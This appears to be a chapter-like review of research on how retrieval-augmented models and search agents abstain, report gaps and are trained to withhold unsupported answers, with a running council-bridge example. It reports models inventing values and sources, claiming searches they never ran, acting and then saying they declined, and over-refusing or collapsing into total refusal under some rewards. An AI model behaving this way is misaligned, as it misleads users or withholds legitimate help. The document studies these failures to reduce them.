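The models had no documents and relied on their own stated confidence. In RAG, the equivalent is to keep the most specific version of a claim that the passages support. A vaguer claim still needs that support. For example, an assistant might conclude from the £900,000 plan that the new bridge's upkeep will average at most £180,000 a year, but that follows only if no other budget pays for it. The assistant could report without any such assumption that the council has set aside £900,000 over five years for all its bridges.

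### When the evidence names only a category

Sometimes the documents are less specific than the question. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) studied this with questions about which disease a drug treats or should not be used for. For example, the correct answer for lovastatin is familial hyperlipidemia, but the page says only that the drug treats hyperlipidemia, a broader family of diseases. The models chose from five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". The table averages three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

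| What the page names | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact disease | 73.9% | 8.8% | 17.3% |
| Only its family | 31.3% | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Neither | 19.8% | 12.3% | 67.9% |

When the page named only the family, the models declined much less often than when it named neither, and about half of their answers were wrong. Some of the difference comes from the questions, because each row covers different facts. Rayeed and colleagues therefore subtracted each model's result on the same question without a page, leaving a 13.8-point gap in how often the models declined. They also edited pages that named the exact disease. Replacing the disease's name with its family's name made the models decline 17.4 points less often than deleting the sentence did.

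Instructing the models to decline when a page named only a broad disease category did not solve the problem. Their refusal rate rose by 15.2 percentage points on those pages, but also by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease and 14.0 points on pages that named neither. The models became more cautious in general but did not learn to recognise a category. Confidence scores also did not separate right answers from wrong ones well, and a 14-billion-parameter model was no more precise on these pages than a 7-billion-parameter one.

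Rayeed and colleagues suggest looking the category up in an ontology, a structured list of what belongs to what:

1. Check whether the page names the answer itself. If so, answer from the page.
2. Otherwise, find the category on the page that belongs to the question. If none fits, abstain.
3. List the members of that category. Answer if one clearly leads, or else return the list.

When the family was right, the list contained the answer 98.5% of the time. Finding that family was the hard step, because a drug's page mentions many diseases, including side effects. When a model chose the family, the list contained the answer for 30.0% of the facts, and the whole process recovered a correct disease for 26.8%. The best way to pick from a list was to take the disease with the most research abstracts and ignore the drug. That is a guess based on popularity, so a service under the strict rule should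 give the list without picking a disease from it.

The category alone may be a good partial answer. In a test without answer options, no model gave the exact disease from a page that named only the disease family, but 17.5–45.0% of the answers gave the family. Rayeed and colleagues treat these answers as another form of failure. But if a resident asks which primary school will close, "The minutes say only that it is a school in the north ward" is useful and accurate. Without "only", the resident might not realise that the papers leave the choice open.

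### Conditions, conflicts and provisional answers

Shao (2026), in *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gives every claim in a medical answer one of four statuses.

| Status | Evidence | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | Strong support | States the claim |
| Condition-limited | Support under certain conditions | States the claim with its conditions |
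| Conflicting | Contradiction or a serious risk | Reports the conflict or risk |
| Omitted | Too little support | Leaves the claim out |

The system scores each claim against each passage for support, conflict and limiting conditions, and keeps the claim's highest score of each kind. Rules that depend on the type of question then turn those three scores into a status for the claim. If the system can't state any claim, it abstains. If there is a serious conflict, it reports the conflict. If all the required claims are certified, it gives a full reply, and otherwise it gives a partial one. For the bridge, an opening date "subject to inspection" would be condition-limited, the building cost certified and the upkeep figure omitted, so the reply would be partial. The system doesn't tell the reader what it omitted, so the council would need to add a gap report.

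On 319 test questions, the system made no unsupported critical claims, kept 99.7% of the usable claims and chose the right kind of reply 90.0% of the time. Fixed score thresholds also avoided unsupported critical claims but chose the right kind of reply only 55.2% of the time. But always choosing the most common kind of reply for each type of question, without reading any evidence, was right 89.3% of the time, and using the type of source as well raised this to 93.1%. The answer key matched a human review on only 73 of 100 questions. Shao tested abstention only by removing all the evidence. The four statuses are a sensible design, but these results are weak evidence that the software assigns them well.

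A claim can also be worth keeping for the next search although it isn't ready for the reply. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2027), in *PCG-RAG*, call such a claim provisional. Their example asks for the architect who converted a London power station into an art museum that opened in 2000. Battersea Power Station fits the first clue, but a system that settles on it will name the architects of the wrong building. PCG-RAG works through each part of the question as follows:

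1. The model reads the passages and labels its answer supported, provisional or insufficient. A provisional answer must cite a source and state which condition is still unconfirmed.
2. The next search looks for that condition. New passages can replace the candidate, here with Bankside, the site of Tate Modern.
3. The system accepts an answer only when it is supported, has citations and has no stated gap.
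4. Later parts may use a provisional name as a search term, but the model judges their answers against the original description.

With Qwen3.8-27B as the language model, PCG-RAG answered 71.3% of questions correctly on BrowseComp-Plus and 64.6% on WebWalkerQA, two tests of difficult web questions. The best competing methods scored 65.9% and 59.4%. Without follow-up searches, PCG-RAG's accuracy fell by 4.3 and 5.0 points. Because that comparison removes the follow-up searches entirely, it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from writing down what information is missing.

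PCG-RAG doesn't show users when part of an answer remained provisional, because its last prompt calls for a single answer. The study also doesn't measure abstention. A council system could copy the stated gap into the reply almost unchanged. For example, if the papers never name the bridge's lead designer, the system might record "Anna Reid" as a provisional answer with the gap "no paper says that Reid led the design".

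### Declining and then answering anyway

Some replies state that the evidence is missing and then supply other information. The *MARO* study calls these hedges and counts them separately from refusals and answers. When asked for the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for its on-demand bus service, MARO replied that the material did not give the figure, then provided the city's subsidies for ordinary buses in 2019 and 2020.

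The study used 10 unanswerable and 90 answerable questions, and ran each system three times. Ranges show the variation between runs. The guarded versions replace an answer with a refusal if the verifier finds support for fewer than half of the answer's claims.

| System | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: hedged | Unanswerable: answered | Answerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RAG | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18–19 |
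| MARO | 0 | 7–9 | 1–3 | 0 |
| MARO with guard | 5–7 | 3–5 | 0 | 7–11 |
| MARO with guard and extra retrieval | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6–8 |

Simple RAG had an explicit instruction to say when it could not confirm an answer. It refused every unanswerable question, but also a fifth of the answerable ones. In the first run, it refused 18 answerable questions. Its search had found at least one relevant passage for 8 of them, but all the relevant passages for only one. Some of the other seven might have allowed a partial answer.

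A yes-or-no measure of abstention would hide these differences. When judging whether a reply had refused correctly, the judge model matched the human verdict in only 45 of 80 cases, while a simple keyword rule matched it in 67.

But the keyword rule would also penalise a good gap report. A reply shorter than 400 characters counts as a refusal if it contains the Korean phrase for "cannot be confirmed". Longer replies with that phrase count as hedges, as do replies with certain other phrases about missing information. A report that explains what the papers contain instead would often fall into the same category as the bus answer.

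The researchers argue that a figure from another year can mislead a reader as much as a confident wrong answer, though they didn't test this on readers. The risk depends on how the reply presents the figure. MARO did give the years, but it introduced the old subsidies with "However", as if they partly answered the question. A grader should therefore check whether the reply offers a related fact as a substitute for the missing one. A reply would pass if it said, "The reports give subsidies for ordinary buses in 2019 and 2020, which do not show the 2024 budget for the on-demand service".

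### Two replies about the bridge

Suppose that the search returns the following evidence for the resident's three questions.

| Part | What the papers say | First draft | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening date | Expected to open on 3 May, subject to inspection | Opens on 3 May | Condition restored |
| Building cost | Final total of £14.2 million | Cost £14.2 million | No change |
| Annual upkeep | £900,000 over five years for all the council's bridges | About £180,000 a year | Figure removed, gap report added |

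A poor reply keeps the first draft and adds a hedge:

> The bridge opens on 3 May and cost £14.2 million to build. The papers do not give an exact upkeep cost, but based on the maintenance plan it should be around £180,000 a year.

The word "exact" suggests that the papers give an approximate cost, and mentioning the plan makes the figure look sourced. The resident cannot tell that the £180,000 is for every bridge the council owns. The reply also presents the opening date as settled.

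A good reply follows the last column:

> The bridge is expected to open on 3 May, subject to inspection (committee minute). It cost £14.2 million to build (final construction account). I did not find an annual upkeep cost for this bridge in the committee minutes, construction accounts or maintenance plans that I searched. The current maintenance plan sets aside £900,000 over five years for all the council's bridges and gives no separate figure for this one. A maintenance budget for this bridge alone would answer the question.

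The answers come first, so a resident who only wanted the date can stop after one sentence. The reply would repeat any typing error in the construction account, but the resident can at least see from the citation which document to check.

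## What search agents do when the search fails

If one search doesn't turn up the bridge's upkeep cost, a search agent can try other words or other documents. This finds some answers that a single search would miss, but gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. After every search, the agent has to decide whether to search again, answer, or stop and report what it couldn't find. The search results are a poor guide to this choice, because a search tool returns its closest matches even when none of them answers the question.

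### Failures with and without a signal

Models are more honest about a failed tool when the failure is obvious. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values held in fictional company systems, such as an account balance, and made the tool fail every time. They counted a reply as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's output couldn't support, or if it declined for a made-up reason such as company policy. None of the replies were dishonest when the tool returned an error or timed out, but 45.3% were dishonest when the tool reported success and returned the word "redacted" in place of the value.

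Adding one sentence to the prompt, which required the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering, cut dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.9% across all types of failure. However, a search tool returns no error when it finds five irrelevant passages, because the search has technically worked.

### A search tool that reports a miss

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what agents do when the search tool reports that it found nothing. They used an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

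The search agents received each question twice, the first time with the full index. The second time, software removed every passage from the question's source articles, about 30 per question, and any other passage that contained the answer. The search tool returned the next-best passages instead, so the agents could not detect the deletion from a shorter list of results.

The researchers kept a question only if the answer appeared in the top 20 passages from the full index and was absent from the top 50 after the deletion. This and other filters left 257 of 2,837 Natural Questions items and 783 of 5,918 HotpotQA items, of which they used 300. They also scanned all 266,969 passages that the agents saw in the second runs and found none with the answer. A correct answer in those runs therefore had to come from the model's memory.

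In the main experiment, the tool acted as a perfect detector of missing source articles. When they were missing, it returned a message instead of passages, saying that it had found nothing reliable and that the index might lack the information. A comparison run left the tool unchanged but told the model, in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), to answer "unknown" if the results held no supporting evidence. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained, averaged over the two question sets.

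| Model | Ordinary search | Added instruction in system prompt | Tool reports a miss | Tool reports a miss and gives advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | Not run | 1% | 5% |

For the first three models, the message cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. Accuracy on answerable questions stayed the same only because a perfect detector never reports a miss on them. The message affected Haiku much more on HotpotQA, where the model abstained on 80% of questions, than on Natural Questions, where it abstained on 34% and more often answered correctly from memory.

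The wording mattered too. These are the averages for the two Qwen models and Haiku:

| What the tool returned | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 24.4% |
| Ordinary passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A short code for "no result" | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% |
| The code, an explanation and advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

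The warning did little because the agents still relied on the passages below it. Withholding the passages worked much better, but the software should still save them because a gap report may need to include a related finding, such as the plan for all the council's bridges.

Search-R1 is a small model trained by reinforcement learning to search, and rewarded only for matching the correct answer. It almost never abstained. When the search tool reported misses, it searched more often and then answered anyway. In 72% of these wrong runs, its reasoning described a finding it had never seen. After four reported misses in a row, for example, it wrote that it had "found out" that Polonius was the father of Laertes. That is true in *Hamlet*, but no search had returned it.

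### When an answer from memory is a fault

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory, whether or not the search tool reported a miss. Their prompt told them to use the tool and to reply "unknown" if they couldn't answer, but it did not forbid answering from memory. Under the strict rule suggested for the council's assistant, these answers are faults even when correct. For a general assistant, whether they are faults depends on how often they are correct and how much harm the wrong ones do.

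After a reported miss, Opus answered 45% of the questions correctly from memory and 47% wrongly. Sonnet answered 33% correctly and 40% wrongly. With an error penalty of 1, both would have scored slightly better by always abstaining. Their true scores are probably higher, because exact string matching marked some correct answers wrong.

The system prompt influenced these two models more than the tool's message did, but it didn't make Opus more accurate. With the added instruction, Opus's correct answers from memory fell by 16 percentage points and its wrong ones by only 4. This is an improvement for the council, since none of those answers had a source, but it would be a loss for a service that allows answers from memory. Chandradevan and colleagues did not test the instruction and the tool's message together on these models.

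The questions are about facts in Wikipedia, many of which a large model has learned. It is much less likely to know what a particular council spends on a bridge, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would abstain more on questions like that. Search-R1 also answered without a source, but it attributed its answer to a search, so the reader has no reason to doubt it.

### What a better detector would gain

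A real search tool needs a detector to decide when to report a miss, and the detectors of insufficient passages described earlier make many mistakes. To show how much those mistakes matter, Chandradevan and colleagues plotted how often the agent abstains on unanswerable questions against the detector's recall, which here means the share of those questions on which the tool reports at least one miss. They drew the curve from runs with no detector, with simulated detectors of known quality and with a perfect detector, then added real detectors.

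These are the results for Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions:

| Detector | At least one miss reported, answer absent | At least one miss reported, answer present | Abstention, answer absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 15.2% |
| Statistics of the search scores | 16.0% | 5.4% | 25.7% |
| Relevance model, strict setting | 25.7% | 4.3% | 29.2% |
| Relevance model, looser setting | 46.3% | 8.2% | 45.1% |
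| Judge model | 61.1% | 28.4% | 53.7% |
| Perfect detector | 100% | 0% | 90.7% |

As a rough guide, if an agent abstains at rate a₀ without a detector and a₁ with a perfect one, a detector with recall r should produce

abstention ≈ a₀ + r(a₁ − a₀).

This gives 27% for the search-score detector, close to the measured 26%, and 61% for the judge model, above the measured 54%. One likely reason for the 7-point gap is that recall counts a question even if the tool reported a miss on only one of the agent's searches and returned passages for the others.

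The curve is useful only for agents that respond to the message. On the same questions, the judge model reported a miss to Opus 5.5 in 66% of unanswerable cases, but Opus abstained in only 0.8%. A builder should therefore measure a₁ with deleted documents before spending money on a detector, and should measure false alarms separately. On HotpotQA, the judge model reported at least one false miss to Haiku on 52% of answerable questions, and Haiku's accuracy fell from 54.0% to 45.3%.

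### The cost of searching on

An agent can also respond to a failed search by continuing to search. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because of unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Giving the models a search tool raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones from about 54% to 48%.

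Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. The clearer problem is cost, which the study measures as

tokens per correct response = Σ(g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses,

where g is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model generated for a question, x the number it read and s the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices, and a proper abstention counts as correct. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the results changed with the search limit as follows:

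| Searches allowed | Correct responses | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Raising the limit from 3 to 19 almost doubled the cost and brought no improvement. Across the whole range, abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. On questions that six models got right, they averaged 0.62 searches when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%. That figure relies on hindsight, since an agent can't know in advance that its next search will be useless.

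The retrieved passages help explain why models often fail to abstain. Models abstained on 89–99% of unanswerable questions when every relevant passage indicated that the question had no answer, but on 16–20% when every relevant passage seemed to support one. Passages indicating that a question has no answer are rare because people mostly write down what they know. Adding ten artificial ones per question to the collection raised abstention by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search seldom ranked them highly. A message from the search tool avoids that problem because it isn't ranked against the passages.

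Xie, Sun and colleagues found a larger effect in HopRefusalBench, their test of defective multi-step questions. When ten models could search, they stopped correctly refusing 20.4–67.3% of the questions they had correctly refused without search, and started correctly refusing only 4.2–16.9% of the others. Some responses would change between any two runs, but the overall rate of correct refusals fell for nine of the ten models. Some models mostly invented answers, while others used all eight searches and never replied.

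Stopping early isn't a safe remedy. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, 2026) found that useful evidence often appeared early but agents kept searching, and that more effort was only weakly related to better answers. Liu separates failures to find evidence from failures to use it. Another search can fix only the first kind, so an agent should decide when to stop based on the evidence rather than the number of searches.

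### Agents that act before they notice the gap

A failed search can do more damage when the agent can also send messages or change records. Suppose an officer asks the council's agent to put the bridge's upkeep cost in a budget return and submit it. If the agent submits a guess and only then reports that the figure was missing, the guess is already in the submitted return.

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated systems. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, so the agent should complete one task and, in the other, decline or ask a question. In one pair, a file's own data gives its version as 2024, but in the second task the official register lists 2025. A model passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

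The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% of those they should have declined. They were best at declining when they lacked a necessary tool and worst when sources conflicted. When the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of failures came after the agent had already received a tool result showing it, so better retrieval wouldn't have prevented them.

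Runs of the tasks that agents should have declined ended in four ways:

| What the agent did | Share |
|---|---|
| Held back and gave a clear refusal or asked a question | 59.9% |
| Held back without clearly declining | 17.8% |
| Went ahead and gave no refusal | 19.7% |
| Went ahead but claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

The second outcome is like leaving out the upkeep figure without comment. The fourth is the rarest and the most misleading, since the user may believe nothing has happened. Comparing the agent's log with its final message, as the test did, is the only reliable way to catch this fourth outcome.

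### Honest reports and premature ones

When a search agent says "I could not find an accessible copy", it may be reporting honestly or it may have given up too soon. To tell which, a tester has to know whether a copy was available. In *AgentHeal*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 225 requests, each for information on a particular web page, and ran each request in three versions: with the page available, with the page blocked but a legitimate alternative elsewhere, and with the page blocked and no acceptable alternative. The barriers included dead links, paywalls and login pages.

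An agent that gives no answer makes a "premature abort" in the second version. In the third, it makes an "honest report" if it correctly explains what blocked it. If only the user can remove the barrier, for example by logging in, it should ask for that. Average success across 13 models fell from 89.4% with the page available to 43.7% with it blocked. The two abilities did not go together:

| Model | Found an acceptable alternative | Reported honestly when there was none |
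|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.7% | 78.2% |
| MiniMax-3.1-Flash | 42.7% | 19.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27.6% | 88.0% |
| Average of all 13 | 35.2% | 58.0% |

Haiku 5.5 was the most honest when no source was available, but it found an alternative barely a quarter of the time when one existed. Not all of the remaining cases were premature aborts, since an agent could also pick a page that only looked right. DeepSeek found more alternatives but averaged over 37 steps when none existed, while Haiku took fewer than 10.

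DeepSeek improved on both results when the researchers added rules on permitted access and a checklist for the final report to its instructions. It found 62.7% of the alternatives and reported honestly in 82.7% of the hopeless cases. The checklist explained when to give the status as "completed", "partial", "infeasible" or "needs user", and how to list the sources used, any substitutions and what had blocked the request. The grading scheme also has a label for a partial answer that names the missing part, which suits the bridge question.

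### What task-completion scores reward

Many agent tests would give no credit for honestly reporting that a search failed. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that this creates a "compliance bias", an incentive to go ahead without the necessary information or permission. GAIA, a test of general assistants, checks only whether the final answer matches the key. In AgentBench's database tasks, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked it. These tests encourage unsupported actions in the same way that question-answering tests with no penalty for errors encourage unsupported answers.

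Completion scores can also reward an agent for doing nothing, and then they measure abstention no better than when they favour action. The paper cites a finding that an agent giving empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and beat GPT-4o.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that an agent should pause before an unjustified step, name what is missing, and then ask the user, make one limited check or hand over to a person. They tested this on 120 hazardous and 24 safe scenarios involving staff records and computer systems. With no policy, GPT-4o stopped 53.3% of the hazardous actions and completed 79.2% of the safe ones. A cautious system prompt raised the share of hazardous actions stopped to 83.3% but cut the share of safe ones completed to 4.2%. With software that checked each action before it ran, the shares were 90.0% and 91.7%.

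The safe set is small, and the prompt did not have this side effect on every model. Still, the result supports enforcing a firm requirement in software where possible. The council's software can block any budget return with an empty or unsourced upkeep field, regardless of the model's output.

### References that do not exist

A failed search can also lead to an invented source. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web links cited by ten systems from 2025 or earlier. They classed a broken link as stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had a copy and as invented if it did not.

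By this measure, 3–13% of links were invented, depending on the system. Two deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. But Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which supplied most of the two agents' links, had a rate of 13.3%, while OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%. The archive is incomplete, so some links counted as invented may once have worked.

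When the researchers gave three models a link checker and let them correct their answers, the share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A working link shows that a page exists, but the page may not support the claim. The council's software can apply a stricter rule and allow citations only to documents that the agent opened.

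### A procedure for stopping and reporting

The experiments support parts of the following procedure, but none of them tested it as a whole.

1. **Track each part separately.** The software records every query, the documents opened and the result. It distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run.
2. **Report misses clearly.** If a detector finds no supporting passage, the tool returns an explanation and suggests another query or "unknown". The system prompt repeats the rule for models that ignore the tool.
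3. **Search again only for a reason.** The agent names what is missing and tries a new term or collection. It stops when it has the evidence, has no promising search left or reaches the limit.
4. **Set the limit on real questions.** Three searches were enough for o4-mini in the over-searching study, but the alternatives in AgentHeal took 4.2 steps to reach on average, so a limit of three could cause premature aborts.
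5. **Require a status before the answer.** The agent marks each part "found", "not found" or "could not check". Only a part marked "found" may receive an answer.
6. **Check the reply against the log.** The software rejects citations to unopened documents and descriptions of searches that never ran. It also blocks any action that depends on a missing value.

For the upkeep question, the log might look like this:

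| Search | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| New bridge annual upkeep | Nothing found | Try other words |
| Bridge maintenance budget | £900,000 over five years for all bridges | Keep as related information |
| Contracts register | Timed out twice | Mark "could not check" |

The assistant could then write:

> I did not find an annual upkeep cost for the new bridge. The maintenance plan gives only a total for all the council's bridges, £900,000 over five years. The figure may be in the contracts register, which I could not search because it did not respond.

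To test the procedure, the council needs another version of each test question in addition to the complete and gap versions. In this version, the answer is in a second collection, which the agent must search again to reach. The council can then check whether an agent that reports gaps honestly also gives up too soon.

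## Training models to withhold unsupported answers

Instructions, evidence checks and software rules compensate for a model's tendency to answer. A developer who can train the model can try to change that tendency. In supervised training, the developer supplies the right response to each example, and training makes that response more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. Either method can teach a model to abstain, but it can also teach the model to guess or to refuse everything, depending on what the examples and rewards leave out.

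### Matched examples with and without the evidence

If every training question comes with passages that answer it, training never penalises an unsupported answer. Supervised training reduces a number called the loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the right answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* that when the evidence is always present, the loss does not measure how the model behaves without it, so a model that abstains when the evidence is missing can have the same loss as one that always guesses.

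Their method trains the model on three versions of each question:

| Version | Passages | Target response |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Passages that support the answer | The answer |
| Conflicting | The same passages and some misleading ones | The answer |
| Unsupported | The misleading passages only | "Insufficient information." |

The loss for one question is

−log P(answer | supported) − log P(answer | conflicting) − 0.5 × log P(abstention | unsupported),

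where P is the probability that the model gives to the target response. The third term is the missing penalty. If the model finds the answer at least as likely as the abstention when the support is gone, the abstention can't have a probability above one half, so the third term is at least 0.35. A model can't reach a very low loss while making this mistake often.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,147 sets of matched examples and tested it on 863 other questions, asking each one with and without the supporting passages. The table shows averages across four datasets.

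| Training | Right, evidence present | Answered anyway, evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| None, but an instruction to abstain | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| Supported and conflicting versions only | 66.1% | 100% |
| Unsupported version only | 0% | 0% |
| All three, with another question's passages in the unsupported version | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| All three, matched | 66.1% | 0% |

The fourth row shows why the training examples have to match. A model trained to abstain when the passages are about something else learns to recognise irrelevant text, but it still answers most unsupported questions when the passages are on the subject. With the instruction alone, the model answered 99.6% of the unsupported questions in TriviaQA. Those questions are about single well-known facts, which a model is more likely to remember.

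Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gave nearly the same results, and the trained Qwen model also abstained when a different search component missed the evidence. The trained Qwen model did much worse with partial evidence, answering 83.1% of the time when one supporting document remained and the rest of the chain was missing. The council's assistant would face this case if the papers named the bridge's design firm but not the lead designer. The training set had no examples of partial evidence, and it is not known whether adding them would help.

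### Three outcomes instead of two

Reinforcement learning can also take account of what a particular model is able to answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a common method called GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

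Suppose a group has one abstention and one invented answer. If a right answer earns +1 and everything else earns −1, both responses get the same reward, so neither has an advantage. If an abstention earns 0 instead, the group's mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the invented answer has an advantage of −1. Under the same rewards, in a group with one abstention and one right answer, the abstention has an advantage of −1.

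These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved passages, averaged over four datasets. R-tuning, the supervised method described earlier, teaches the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Two outcomes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three outcomes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

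The two-outcome reward produced the most right answers and nearly eliminated abstention. By these figures, the three-outcome reward is better if the error penalty L is above about 0.27. On the hard MuSiQue questions, however, the model trained with the three-outcome reward answered 15.0% correctly and 15.9% incorrectly, so at L = 1 it would have scored slightly higher by never answering.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps rewards of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, but makes the reward for abstaining an adjustable constant instead of fixing it at 0. If that constant were 0.5, answering would have a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

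### How a fixed reward can end in total refusal

A fixed reward for abstaining can lead a model to abstain on everything. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traced this collapse in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, trained on questions from Natural Questions without any documents. Among the groups of responses that affect how often a model abstains, the most common kind early in training had only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always has the advantage in such a group.

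Making the reward for abstaining smaller doesn't help much, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. In a group with one abstention worth 0.05 and one wrong answer worth 0, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the abstention were worth 1. Abstaining is also easy, since it takes one stock phrase, while a right answer takes knowledge or a successful search. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the model gets no signal that could lead it back to answering. In one of Gao and colleagues' runs, with batches of 64, Llama quickly reached 100% abstention.

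Their remedy makes the reward depend on the group:

| Group | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No right answers | None occur | +1 | −1 |

The group-dependent reward still favours abstention in groups without a right answer, so training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under this simpler reward, groups without a right answer have no effect on training, so the model can improve its answers before it learns to abstain. The other half use the group-dependent reward, so that the model still abstains sometimes. In the second stage, all questions use the group-dependent reward. When Gao and colleagues used only the simpler reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

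The table shows Llama's results on Natural Questions and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that it did not train on.

| Training | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: wrong | BioASQ: right | BioASQ: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 55.8% | 43.9% |
| Two outcomes | 56.3% | 43.7% | 66.0% | 34.0% |
| Three outcomes, fixed | 34.9% | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 57.7% | 9.5% |

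Gao and colleagues rank KARL first, but the choice between it and the fixed reward depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer, because KARL gives more right answers and more wrong ones. KARL is better on Natural Questions if L is below 1.5, and on BioASQ if L is below 3.4. A council that uses L = 3 would prefer the fixed reward for questions like those in Natural Questions and KARL for questions like those in BioASQ, provided that training with the fixed reward didn't collapse.

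KARL also treats a question as known if any response in the group is right, even by luck, and then penalises every abstention in that group. Training a model to follow the strict rule against answering from memory would also require the grader to check that the evidence supports each answer.

### A different abstention reward for each question

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, applied a similar idea to search agents. Their method, AWA-RL, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a variable reward for abstaining. Before training for abstention, they estimate the agent's chance p of answering each question correctly, with a minimum of 0.05. The basic reward for abstaining is

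B = 1 − p^γ,

where γ, between 0 and 1, is a "courage" factor chosen by the developer. A smaller γ makes abstaining less attractive.

An attempt has an expected reward of p and abstaining has a reward of 1 − p^γ, so the two are equal when p + p^γ = 1. This happens at p = 0.5 for γ = 1 and at about p = 0.245 for γ = 0.2. For a question with p = 0.3, the reward for abstaining is 0.70 when γ = 1 and 0.21 when γ = 0.2, so the agent does better to abstain in the first case and answer in the second. Zhang and colleagues describe the expected reward of an attempt as p^γ, but their formula gives a right answer a reward of 1 regardless of γ.

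A batch correction then adjusts the reward if the agent abstains too often or too rarely. Let m be the expected abstention rate, which is 1 minus the average of p^γ over the batch, and a the actual rate. The final reward for abstaining is

B − (a − m)/(1 − m) × (B + 1), if a is at least m, and

B + (m − a)/m × (1 − B), if a is below m.

For the same question with γ = 0.2 and m = 25%, the reward for abstaining falls from 0.21 to −0.03 if the agent abstains on 40% of the batch. If it abstains on only 10%, the reward rises to 0.69, and abstaining becomes the better choice. The correction thus acts like a quota and can override the break-even point. To prevent sudden swings, the software averages the excess or shortfall over recent steps and rounds it.

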